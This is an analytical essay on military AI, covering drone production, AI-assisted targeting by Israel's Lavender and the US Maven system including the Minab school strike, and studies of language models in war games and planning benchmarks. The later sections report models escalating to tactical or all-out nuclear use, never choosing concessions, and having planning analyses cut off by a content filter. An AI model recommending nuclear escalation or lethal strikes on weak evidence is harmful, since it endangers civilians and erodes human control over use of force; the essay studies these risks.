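The best object-detection models that fit on small devices perform about 30 per cent worse than the laboratory versions. Drone makers in Ukraine can use cheap Chinese parts and pay workers about $500 a month, while American manufacturers face restrictions on Chinese parts and pay workers roughly ten times as much. Replicator, a Pentagon programme launched in 2023 to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, had delivered only hundreds of drones by its deadline. Most were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, too much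 for an army to treat them as disposable when they perform poorly.

The cultural barrier is partly a failure to report bad news. For a decade the Army tried to pair Apache helicopters with an ageing drone called the Shadow, and some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed. Steckler's squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the project. Ukraine's method depends on honest feedback, which soldiers can't give if they would be punished for saying that a drone doesn't work.

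Even with good drones, American units would have to write new doctrine, train operators and manage crowded airspace and radio frequencies. They would also need permission to fire, which pilots say took about five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Steckler expects a major war to remove most of the barriers, though perhaps too late to build the factories and train the troops.

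He wants to modernise testing and oversight rather than remove them, and criticises the Pentagon for cutting its central testing office's staff by nearly 74 per cent. He thinks Ukraine's quick approvals suit cheap drones with human pilots but not more autonomous systems, whose failures could do more damage. Cutting tests could also slow adoption. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, an American warship captain put off installing an AI software update because it was uncertain how it would work in combat. Better testing and training might have persuaded the captain to install it.

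## AI-assisted target selection in Gaza and Iran

Ukrainian pilots who use terminal guidance choose the target before the software takes over. Israel and the United States also use AI earlier, to recommend whom or what to attack. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force notes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) that Israel has done so for years. Software used this way can recommend the wrong target, and the person who approves the recommendation may see little of the evidence behind it.

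### Lavender

Most of what outsiders know about Israel's Lavender system comes from an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspected militants.

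By their account, the army adopted Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and judged 90 per cent of them correct. Officers then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that pace, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check would catch women whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but it would miss almost all the men marked by mistake.

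The 10 per cent error rate covers only some of the possible mistakes. Staff compared Lavender's labels with the army's view of who belonged to Hamas, so an error in that view could make a wrong label look right. The rate also depended on how loosely the army defined membership. One source complained that the training data had counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. The rate leaves out relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on correctly identified men. If the rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly listed, but nobody has published how many of them the army attacked.

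The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The broadly matching accounts of six insiders are substantial evidence, though outsiders can't check the sample or the review times. The insiders' and the army's accounts contradict each other less than they seem to, because an army can require an independent examination while its officers spend 20 seconds on it.

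### How Maven turns data into a target

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how US forces used the Maven Smart System, built by the American software company Palantir, in that war. Maven collected radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications, and combined them into one picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that commanders had previously needed "eight or nine systems" for this.

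Commanders could ask Maven for all targets of one kind, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and have it rank them by strategic importance. For each target, it suggested a unit, a direction of attack and a munition. After a strike, it could process the damage reports and generate a new list within minutes.

Accounts differ on how much of this work involved Claude, a large language model from the American company Anthropic that became part of Maven in late 2024. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor article, describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude did not directly create targets but helped to identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That probably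 overstates Claude's role, since other accounts give 1,000 as the number of targets US forces struck with help from Maven as a whole. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic in a dispute over limits in its contract.

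Maven handles both moving and fixed targets, which are prone to different errors. A missile launcher on the move has to be found in live imagery, and image recognition may mislabel it. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. A fixed site, such as a naval base, is usually in a database already, so software doesn't need to find it. These percentages are therefore little help in judging whether an attack on it is justified, which depends on whether the database entry is still correct.

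People have several chances to catch an outdated entry in the target data. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplies this data to US Central Command, which runs the war. Intelligence officers are supposed to check older data against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Military lawyers examine the target list, and reviewers look at the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Commanders can also order "target vetting", an optional check of the underlying intelligence, before they decide whether to strike.

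These checks add little if each reviewer assumes that someone else has already verified the target. In 1999, US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA, using outdated maps, had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

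### The tempo of the Iran war

The figure of 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours comes from press reports. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) attributes it to The Washington Post. On 8 April the White House said that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, or roughly a third of the first-day figure. Brian Hudson's article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) puts the total at 13,500 strikes and says that Maven supported almost all of them.

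A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. This rate does not measure how long an officer had to think about each target, because many people worked in parallel and Central Command had been compiling its list of fixed targets for decades. Analysts have plenty of time to check each entry on a long list prepared in peacetime, but the entries can also go out of date.

Central Command's leaders regard the speed as a success. Admiral Brad Cooper, its commander, said AI did in seconds work that once took hours or days, and that US forces had achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days. Speed also protected American aircrews. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force special operations, said threat intelligence used to take 20 or 30 minutes to reach the cockpit and now took two or three seconds. Brennan accepts these advantages but argues that analysts must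 know when to question the AI's output.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that faster strikes gained the United States much. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes him as saying that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". When the article appeared in late November, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz. The Pentagon, however, has committed itself to Maven. It made the system a programme of record in March, a status meant to secure long-term funding, and more than 100,000 personnel were using it by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

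### The strike on the Minab school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, occupied a building that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that sometime from 2013 to 2016, a fence went up between the building and the base. Watchtowers were removed, three public entrances opened, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. A Washington Post analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) on 11 March, dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. A play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017.

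People briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry told The New York Times in March that Defense Intelligence Agency data still labelled the building a military target, and that officers at US Central Command had used that data to create the coordinates for the strike.

At least one analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. According to Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, Bloomberg's sources similarly said in September that some analysts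 had identified the changes but that the information never reached the main targeting database.

Bloomberg also reported, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), that Maven included the site among those it recommended for attack on the first day of the war. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. They also said that civilian-harm specialists, whose job is to look for people and buildings that a strike should spare, did not assess the site. The sources did not claim that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

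The first missile hit on the morning of 28 February, shortly after 11.15 by one teacher's account. The school had just announced that it was closing because war had begun, and many parents say they had 30 minutes or less to collect their children. A second missile struck within a minute or so, and a Red Crescent doctor said it hit an area where staff had gathered pupils for shelter.

Counts of the dead vary, partly because early totals came before forensic teams had identified many of the bodies. Iran's state broadcaster reported 40 dead within hours of the strike. Iranian state media later reported 168, and Iranian officials at least 175. On 9 April the local prosecutor lowered the total to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month-old fetus. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) still gave about 180 in May, and a UN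 communication in July mentioned at least 168, though not as a final count. Airwars (2026), in an assessment last updated in October, identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. A UN fact-finding mission reported the same two numbers in September and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The figure of 157 is the best supported because it rests on a list of names that others can check.

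### The Pentagon's inquiry

According to EconoTimes, the Pentagon had not published its findings or announced a release date as of 23 October 2026.

The US military knew the basic facts early on. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely to be responsible. According to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer, a US official said the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the site of the school. A fuller investigation began in March, and Admiral Cooper told Congress in May that it was "coming to an end". He said it was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported, citing CNN, that the Pentagon had delayed a standard intelligence review of the strike.

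President Trump has contradicted the reported findings. In March he said that Iran had struck the school, although the missile was a Tomahawk and the United States is the only country in the war that uses them. In June he said, "I don't think it was us." *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that more than two dozen Democratic senators asked in July for an unclassified account within a week. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing.

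On 15 October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings of the school strike investigation until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called for their release the same day, according to *Gillibrand urges release of Iran school strike report after reported delay* (2026). Five days later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the investigation was still under way and the results would come out "when the time comes", according to *Хегсет* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. Until the results are released, nearly everything known about how the school got onto the strike list comes from anonymous officials, some of whose agencies may be at fault.

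### Was the machine to blame?

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, said in March that AI was not to blame. They blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs for target lists. They said AI was unlikely to make such an error and might have caught it, because software can compare old and new images pixel by pixel and search the internet for a school. Even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up this school. A week earlier, officials had told The New York Times that the error was unlikely to be the result of new technology and probably reflected human error.

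This argument has considerable merit. The Belgrade bombing shows that people can make the same kind of mistake without any AI. Albergotti also reports that reviewers who spotted something odd would normally have asked for a computer comparison of the images, and that it is unclear whether anyone did. But the 2019 note weakens the idea that human perception was the problem, because an analyst did see the school. The military lost that information between two computer systems, and a more perceptive machine would not have helped if its warning had also gone into the wrong system.

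Saying that software would have noticed a school is also easy in hindsight, when everyone knows where to look. Nobody has published a fair test, which would give the software old and new images of several hundred sites, some still military and some converted long ago, and count both the conversions it caught and the bases it wrongly flagged as converted.

Better machine vision can lead to wrongful strikes as well as prevent them. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an attack near Barisha, Syria, in 2019, during the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from work. The US military rejected his claim and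 never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the people using the software misjudged who was in a vehicle it had correctly detected.

Shabibi also found that civilian harm in Somalia rose when the US military introduced Maven there. That doesn't show that AI caused the rise, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017.

In September, Bloomberg's sources focused on why nobody stopped the Minab error rather than where it began. They said that Maven had reduced work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Their account is consistent with what the officials said in March, since an outdated record can cause a mistake that staff then miss because of automation bias. It also fits the experiments in which people followed a machine most readily when they could not check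 the answer themselves, though Israeli military personnel in another experiment were warier of AI than of human analysts.

Still, the evidence for overreliance at Minab is thin. It consists of opinions from a few people who took part in the review about their colleagues' state of mind. The staff might have approved the site just as quickly if it had come from a typed list, as the planners of the Belgrade strike apparently did. Maven's logs could help settle this if they record how long each reviewer spent on the site and whether anyone opened a recent image. Investigators could also compare how often reviewers rejected Maven's recommendations with how often they rejected targets proposed by people. If the two rates were similar for similar targets, it would be hard to put much blame on trust in Maven.

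Other critics place most of the blame on the decision to remove the people who did the checking. A Pentagon programme that began in 2022 called for planners to map where civilians were before an attack, but the administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials interviewed for *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) said the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced the harm to civilians over the following year. Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026).

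If a specialist needs half an hour to check one target for signs of civilian use, ten specialists could check 1,000 targets in 50 hours each, a little over a working week. One specialist would need 500 hours, or about three months. The half-hour is a guess, and nobody knows whether the full team would have checked this building. But a specialist who checked it would have found a school with its own website, painted play areas and a separate entrance, so the cuts probably mattered.

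Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded and directed Project Maven, accepts parts of all these explanations. He told Albergotti that there was a risk of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs", and he told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. If he is right, the shortage of people to check targets began long before the 2025 cuts.

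A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip target vetting before the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether it used the optional vetting process. That seems the most important gap in the public record, because we can't tell whether officers vetted the building and the check failed, or whether someone decided to skip the check, which would have little to do with the quality of the software.

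The Minab school strike illustrates a warning from the congressional hearing of 16 September, reported by Oliverio, that human approval may not ensure control. General David Petraeus, the former Central Command chief, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision to strike the school. He is very likely right, since US procedures require a person to make that decision. But a commander who approves a target labelled as a naval facility has not decided to attack a school, and his approval is only as reliable as the earlier checks.

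### More AI as the remedy

Central Command responded to the strike partly by giving AI more tasks. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for updating planned targets before a strike.

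Using public information is probably the most valuable of these changes, because a program that checks a target against a commercial map or a school's website may catch mistakes in the database the target came from. Checking against that same database would only repeat them. Some targeting experts had suggested automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps and having people review anything that looked wrong.

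The usefulness of software that checks target lists for civilian sites depends on how many false alarms it raises. In a hypothetical example, 50 of 13,000 targets are civilian, and the software flags 80 per cent of those and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the rest. It flags about 690 targets, of which only 40 are civilian. Reviewing 690 targets carefully is far easier than reviewing 13,000, but a reviewer who finds that 16 out of 17 flags are false alarms may start to dismiss them. The ten civilian sites that the software missed might also be in more danger than before, because people would assume that it had cleared them.

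Maven still can't correct the military's official databases. If it flags a converted building, someone with the time and authority has to enter the change in MIDB by hand. Otherwise the warning may end up where the 2019 note did. Some defence officials and outside experts told Bloomberg they still feared deadly errors from outdated intelligence.

### The effect of volume

Faster recommendations can increase the number of wrongful strikes even if the software makes no more mistakes per target. If a system makes *N* recommendations a day, a share *e* of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the wrong ones, then

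wrong approvals per day = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

The rates in the following table are invented, because nobody has published real ones for Maven or Lavender.

| | Slower process | Faster process |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations a day | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations, at 5% | 5 | 50 |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | One half | One fifth |
| Wrong approvals a day | 2.5 | 40 |

The volume rises tenfold, while wrong approvals rise sixteenfold to 40 a day. If reviewers still caught half the errors at the higher volume, there would be 25 wrong approvals a day, so weaker checking accounts for the other 15.

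Checking would probably weaken as recommendations increase, because reviewers would have less time for each one. Twenty reviewers who each work eight hours a day have 96 minutes for each of 100 recommendations, but less than ten minutes for each of 1,000. The military would need 200 reviewers to keep the 96 minutes. Reviewers would have to catch 95 per cent of the errors to get back to 2.5 wrong approvals a day without better software. If they still caught only a fifth, the software's error rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

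The calculation does not account for correlated errors. If analysts neglected one region for ten years, every entry there could be out of date, and a ranked list that drew heavily on that region would contain far more errors than average. Iran's navy became a top priority for attack when the war began, but The New York Times reports that it had not been a top priority for the DIA, which had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on other countries.

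Supporters of faster targeting could object that the table should compare errors over a whole war rather than per day. If there are 10,000 recommendations to review, and the slower process takes 100 days and approves 250 wrong targets while the faster one takes ten days and approves 400, the faster process makes 60 per cent more errors in total. That is bad, but far less than the sixteenfold increase per day, and ending the war 90 days sooner might well save more lives than the additional errors would take.

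This objection holds if the list of targets is fixed. But Feldstein says that militaries use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and Maven can produce a new list minutes after a strike. In that case the faster process keeps recommending 1,000 targets a day instead of finishing early, and after 100 days reviewers have approved 4,000 wrong ones.

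## Language models in war games and military planning

The version of Maven that US forces used against Iran included a large language model, reportedly to scan and summarise documents. Staff could also ask such a model what an enemy is likely to do, or have it draft a plan. The evidence on how well models would do these tasks seems to conflict. In simulated crises, language models have often escalated, occasionally as far as all-out nuclear war. But in a US Air Force planning experiment, the best AI tool produced workable plans twice as often as military personnel.

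### Simulated crises

A war game puts players in an imaginary conflict and has them decide what to do, usually over several turns. Two studies from 2024 shaped the debate about language models as players. Rivera and colleagues had five models of the time, including GPT-4, make decisions for imaginary countries. All five escalated at first, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and easily swayed by the framing of the scenario.

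Payne, of King's College London, then ran a longer experiment with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast the other side's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved.

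The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the 21 games. Threats of a strategic nuclear attack, which would hit the enemy's homeland, occurred in 76 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because random accidents in the simulation made its actions more extreme than the ones it had chosen. Neither side used any of the eight options for making concessions in any game.

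GPT-5.2 was the most sensitive to time pressure. In games without a deadline it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost all four games against other models. In the eight games with a deadline it used them every time and won six. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not completely separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenario.

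The rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had escalated more, and a large enough lead won the game. Players could surrender or hold out until the last turn, but they could not end the crisis by negotiation. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, also complains that aggression was associated with winning and that the accidents forced players to escalate. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the refusal to concede came from the models and how much from rules under which concessions lost territory.

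The instructions may also have influenced the models' apparent personalities. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman" because it was erratic and described its unpredictability as a tool. But the briefing for one of the two leaders described him as unpredictable and his decision style as "intuitive with bravado", a phrase Gemini repeated when it explained its moves. Payne points out that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in each role, which suggests that the briefing does not fully explain the models' styles.

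### The same model in different games

GPT-5.2 also took part in two other experiments published in 2026, which show how much the set-up matters. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models each made a single decision at the end of a board game. Each advised a nuclear-armed country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons. Launching guaranteed victory. According to the instructions, which did not mention civilians or ethics, the country's leaders expected to win.

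Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models for advice in 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models had five options, from no escalation to nuclear use, and could not win points. CSIS and Scale AI, which sells AI to the military, produced the benchmark together.

| Experiment | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
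|---|---|---|
| Payne | Long game without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Long game with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent | One decision, with victory guaranteed by launching | 93–100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation in a crisis | Under 2% of responses |

These percentages measure somewhat different things. A long game gives a model many chances to use a nuclear weapon, so a model with a 2 per cent chance of using one on each turn would do so at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. Game length can't explain the results of Touchent's experiment, though, where GPT-5.2 had only one chance and nearly always launched.

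League and Dawson (2026), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that AI players escalate because of the objective they are given. They put two nuclear-armed states into a border crisis and let the AI players set their own goals. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. However, they ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu as Payne's did. League and Dawson propose running one model a few hundred times to find out which difference matters.

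Panda and Reddie, who use war games to study nuclear crises, attribute language models' difficulty de-escalating to their training text. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they note that the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that little has been written about how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on enemies believing it.

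Training and the game could both be part of the explanation. The same GPT-5.2 went from almost never choosing nuclear use to almost always choosing it, which training alone can't explain. The game alone can't explain why, in two of Touchent's three scenarios, GPT-5.2 launched every time in English and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

### Sensitivity to wording

Small changes to a question can also alter the answer. In Touchent's scenario where the model's side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs when prompted in English and in none when prompted in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to write all reasoning in English, the launch rate rose to 93 per cent. When the instruction specified Japanese instead, the rate was 37 per cent. Each figure rests on only 30 runs, but the differences are too large to be chance. A programmer might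 well add such an instruction without suspecting that it could affect whether the model recommends going to war.

Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options, so a staff officer who asked twice might have received quite different advice the second time. Gemini was the most consistent model but also recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of responses.

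The models' recommendations also varied by country. They recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of responses when they advised North Korea and in 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of the variation may be sensible.

Newer models are still sensitive to framing. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland and found that all eight models escalated more when the scenario stressed coercion. Escalation included harsh rhetoric and economic pressure, so the result is weak evidence about the risk of war.

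### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI on much narrower problems in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series. In the second experiment, in August 2025, software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. The Department of War reported that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that the software was about as accurate as people.

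That comes to roughly 300 solutions per problem, far more than a commander could read. About one tool, 70 per cent of its recommendations were valid, though a single change to its algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 90 of 300 solutions would be faulty, and someone would have to avoid choosing one of them.

In the third experiment, in September 2025, people and AI tools drew up courses of action, which are outline plans for achieving a commander's aim. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft whose base was damaged and protecting a disabled ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that AI produced plans in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. Of the plans from the best tool, 97 per cent were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the human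 plans.

The comparison favoured the software in several ways. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the Air Force deliberately gave participants unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which people tended to forget under pressure. The company behind the best tool had cleaned the data and reformatted the spreadsheets so its software could read them.

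The 97 per cent figure is also the best result from several tools, while the 48 per cent is for the human planners as a whole, and the best of them may have done much better. The Air Force judged the plans itself, and neither account mentions whether the judges knew which ones came from software. Still, the gap is large, and these advantages are unlikely to explain all of it.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. His team observed no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output), but neither account identifies which tools used language models. The success of DASH may therefore be due more to other kinds of planning software than to language models like those that escalated conflicts in war games.

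### Why planning is easier to score than strategy

An expert can check whether a plan for a DASH problem stays within the problem's limits. A plan that sends an aircraft farther than its fuel allows, for example, is wrong. In a nuclear crisis, experts may disagree about whether a threat would deter the enemy or provoke it, and they can't run the crisis again to find out. A model that searches quickly through routes, weapons and timings could therefore be excellent at DASH problems but of little help in a nuclear crisis.

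Planning is also harder to score when the task is to understand a situation rather than find a workable option. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on mission analysis, in which a staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a solution. Each of ten imaginary crises came with ten to twelve documents, some incomplete or contradictory. Experts wrote 1,257 criteria, covering what a good analysis requires and which mistakes it should avoid, and another language model graded the results against them.

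The best model got 62 per cent of these items right. Across the models, briefs met 58 per cent of the requirements that a single document answered outright, but only 33 per cent of those that called for inference. About 60 per cent of the failures were omissions. In one crisis involving Cuba, the documents named seven partner governments, but Claude Opus 5 wrote only of "willing regional partners". A reader might not notice the omission until the staff needed to know which countries would provide bases.

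DASH could not detect this kind of failure because it scored the share of proposed plans that would work. Failing to propose a better plan would not have lowered the score.

Even on mission analysis, experts don't fully agree on what counts as a good answer. Four trained planners judged the same 190 items from the models' briefs and split evenly on 26. Their overall agreement was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI grader agreed with the planners about as well as they agreed with one another, so it was a reasonable stand-in for a planner, but its marks depend on standards that planners dispute.

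### From a game to a command post

These games show that a model can recommend nuclear use, but they are poor evidence of how often one would do so in a real command post. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from under 2 per cent to 100 per cent across set-ups, and no published experiment has used the instructions, documents and software of a real headquarters.

The games also leave out the officer who receives the advice. Panda and Reddie argue that war games are meant to study human judgement, so a game between models can teach us about the models but very little about how people would fight a nuclear war. League and Dawson reply that people and AI may increasingly make such decisions together, so the models' behaviour is worth studying too. They have a point, but their reasoning supports experiments with mixed teams of people and AI. An officer might reject a reckless recommendation immediately, or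 accept it under time pressure, as some participants did in the experiments on automation bias.

Most nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A language model is therefore more likely to influence which options reach a leader than to launch a weapon. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that often suggest nuclear threats could make such threats seem normal. This risk exists even if the tools almost never recommend nuclear use.

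Models may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the current situation. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic war games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. If a planner asked such a model about a new kind of crisis, it might fluently describe a past crisis instead.

A command post would also have to cope with more mundane failures, such as incomplete output. The content filter on Claude Fable 5.1 cut off nine of its mission analyses mid-sentence, including all those for one crisis. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues graded the unfinished analyses as they were and counted them as refusals, because they consider refusing to plan for some crises a property of the system.

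### Human players

People also misjudge crises, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did in 1988, so it is fair to ask whether models do worse than the people they would advise. Payne calls the rates of nuclear use in his game remarkably high by historical standards, but no people played it. League and Dawson think war games encourage players to act when real leaders would hold back. Payne would need people to play under the same rules to separate the effect of the models from the effect of the game.

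*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with groups of students at American universities in four simulated crises, including disputes over Taiwan and Greenland. The models and students received the same briefings and options. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched about 17 to 33 per cent of the time, and by the second round the models matched the students' decisions no better than guessing would have.

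This doesn't mean the models played badly, because a second group of students representing the same country or organisation might have disagreed with the first just as often. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. Claude and Gemini escalated the most, while the students were somewhere in the middle.

Together with Lamparth and colleagues' study, this suggests that some models escalate more than people in the same game, though it does not suggest that people are reliably restrained. The students were not officers, and the models in the earlier study are obsolete. On the narrower DASH problems, the best software clearly made fewer mistakes than the people it competed against. MA-Bench included no analyses written by people, which take a team a week or more to write, so a real staff might score higher or lower than 62 per cent.

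Another disadvantage of models, which an average score does not show, is that every copy has the same biases, as League and Dawson point out. Asking a model a thousand times therefore measures those biases precisely without correcting them. Like drones that run the same software, ten headquarters that rely on one model may all make the same mistake. Ten human staffs can share a mistake too, especially if they trained at the same schools, but they are more likely to include someone who disagrees.

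### Conditions for relying on decision support

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) offers commanders three tests for deciding when to use AI decision support. The title refers to King Croesus, who was told by an oracle that he would destroy a great empire if he attacked Persia, and who lost his own empire when he did.

Their first test is whether everyone understands the system's scope, meaning which tasks it should and should not perform. A tool that calculates what a sniper can see from a hilltop has a clear scope, but an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence and sends orders to drones does not. Its users will probably try it on tasks that nobody has tested. Predictions about people need particular scrutiny because an enemy commander can change his mind, whereas a missile's path follows known physical laws.

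The second test is whether the data support the system's conclusions. Weather forecasters have enormous numbers of past observations, but a model predicting uprisings has at most a few hundred past cases to learn from. Enemies also hide their forces and plant false information. Simulations can fill gaps in the data when engineers understand the process, as with missiles and ships, but they are much less useful for social and political decisions. By this test, DASH's routing problems are promising, but forecasting how a rival would respond to a nuclear threat is not, because there has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states to learn from.

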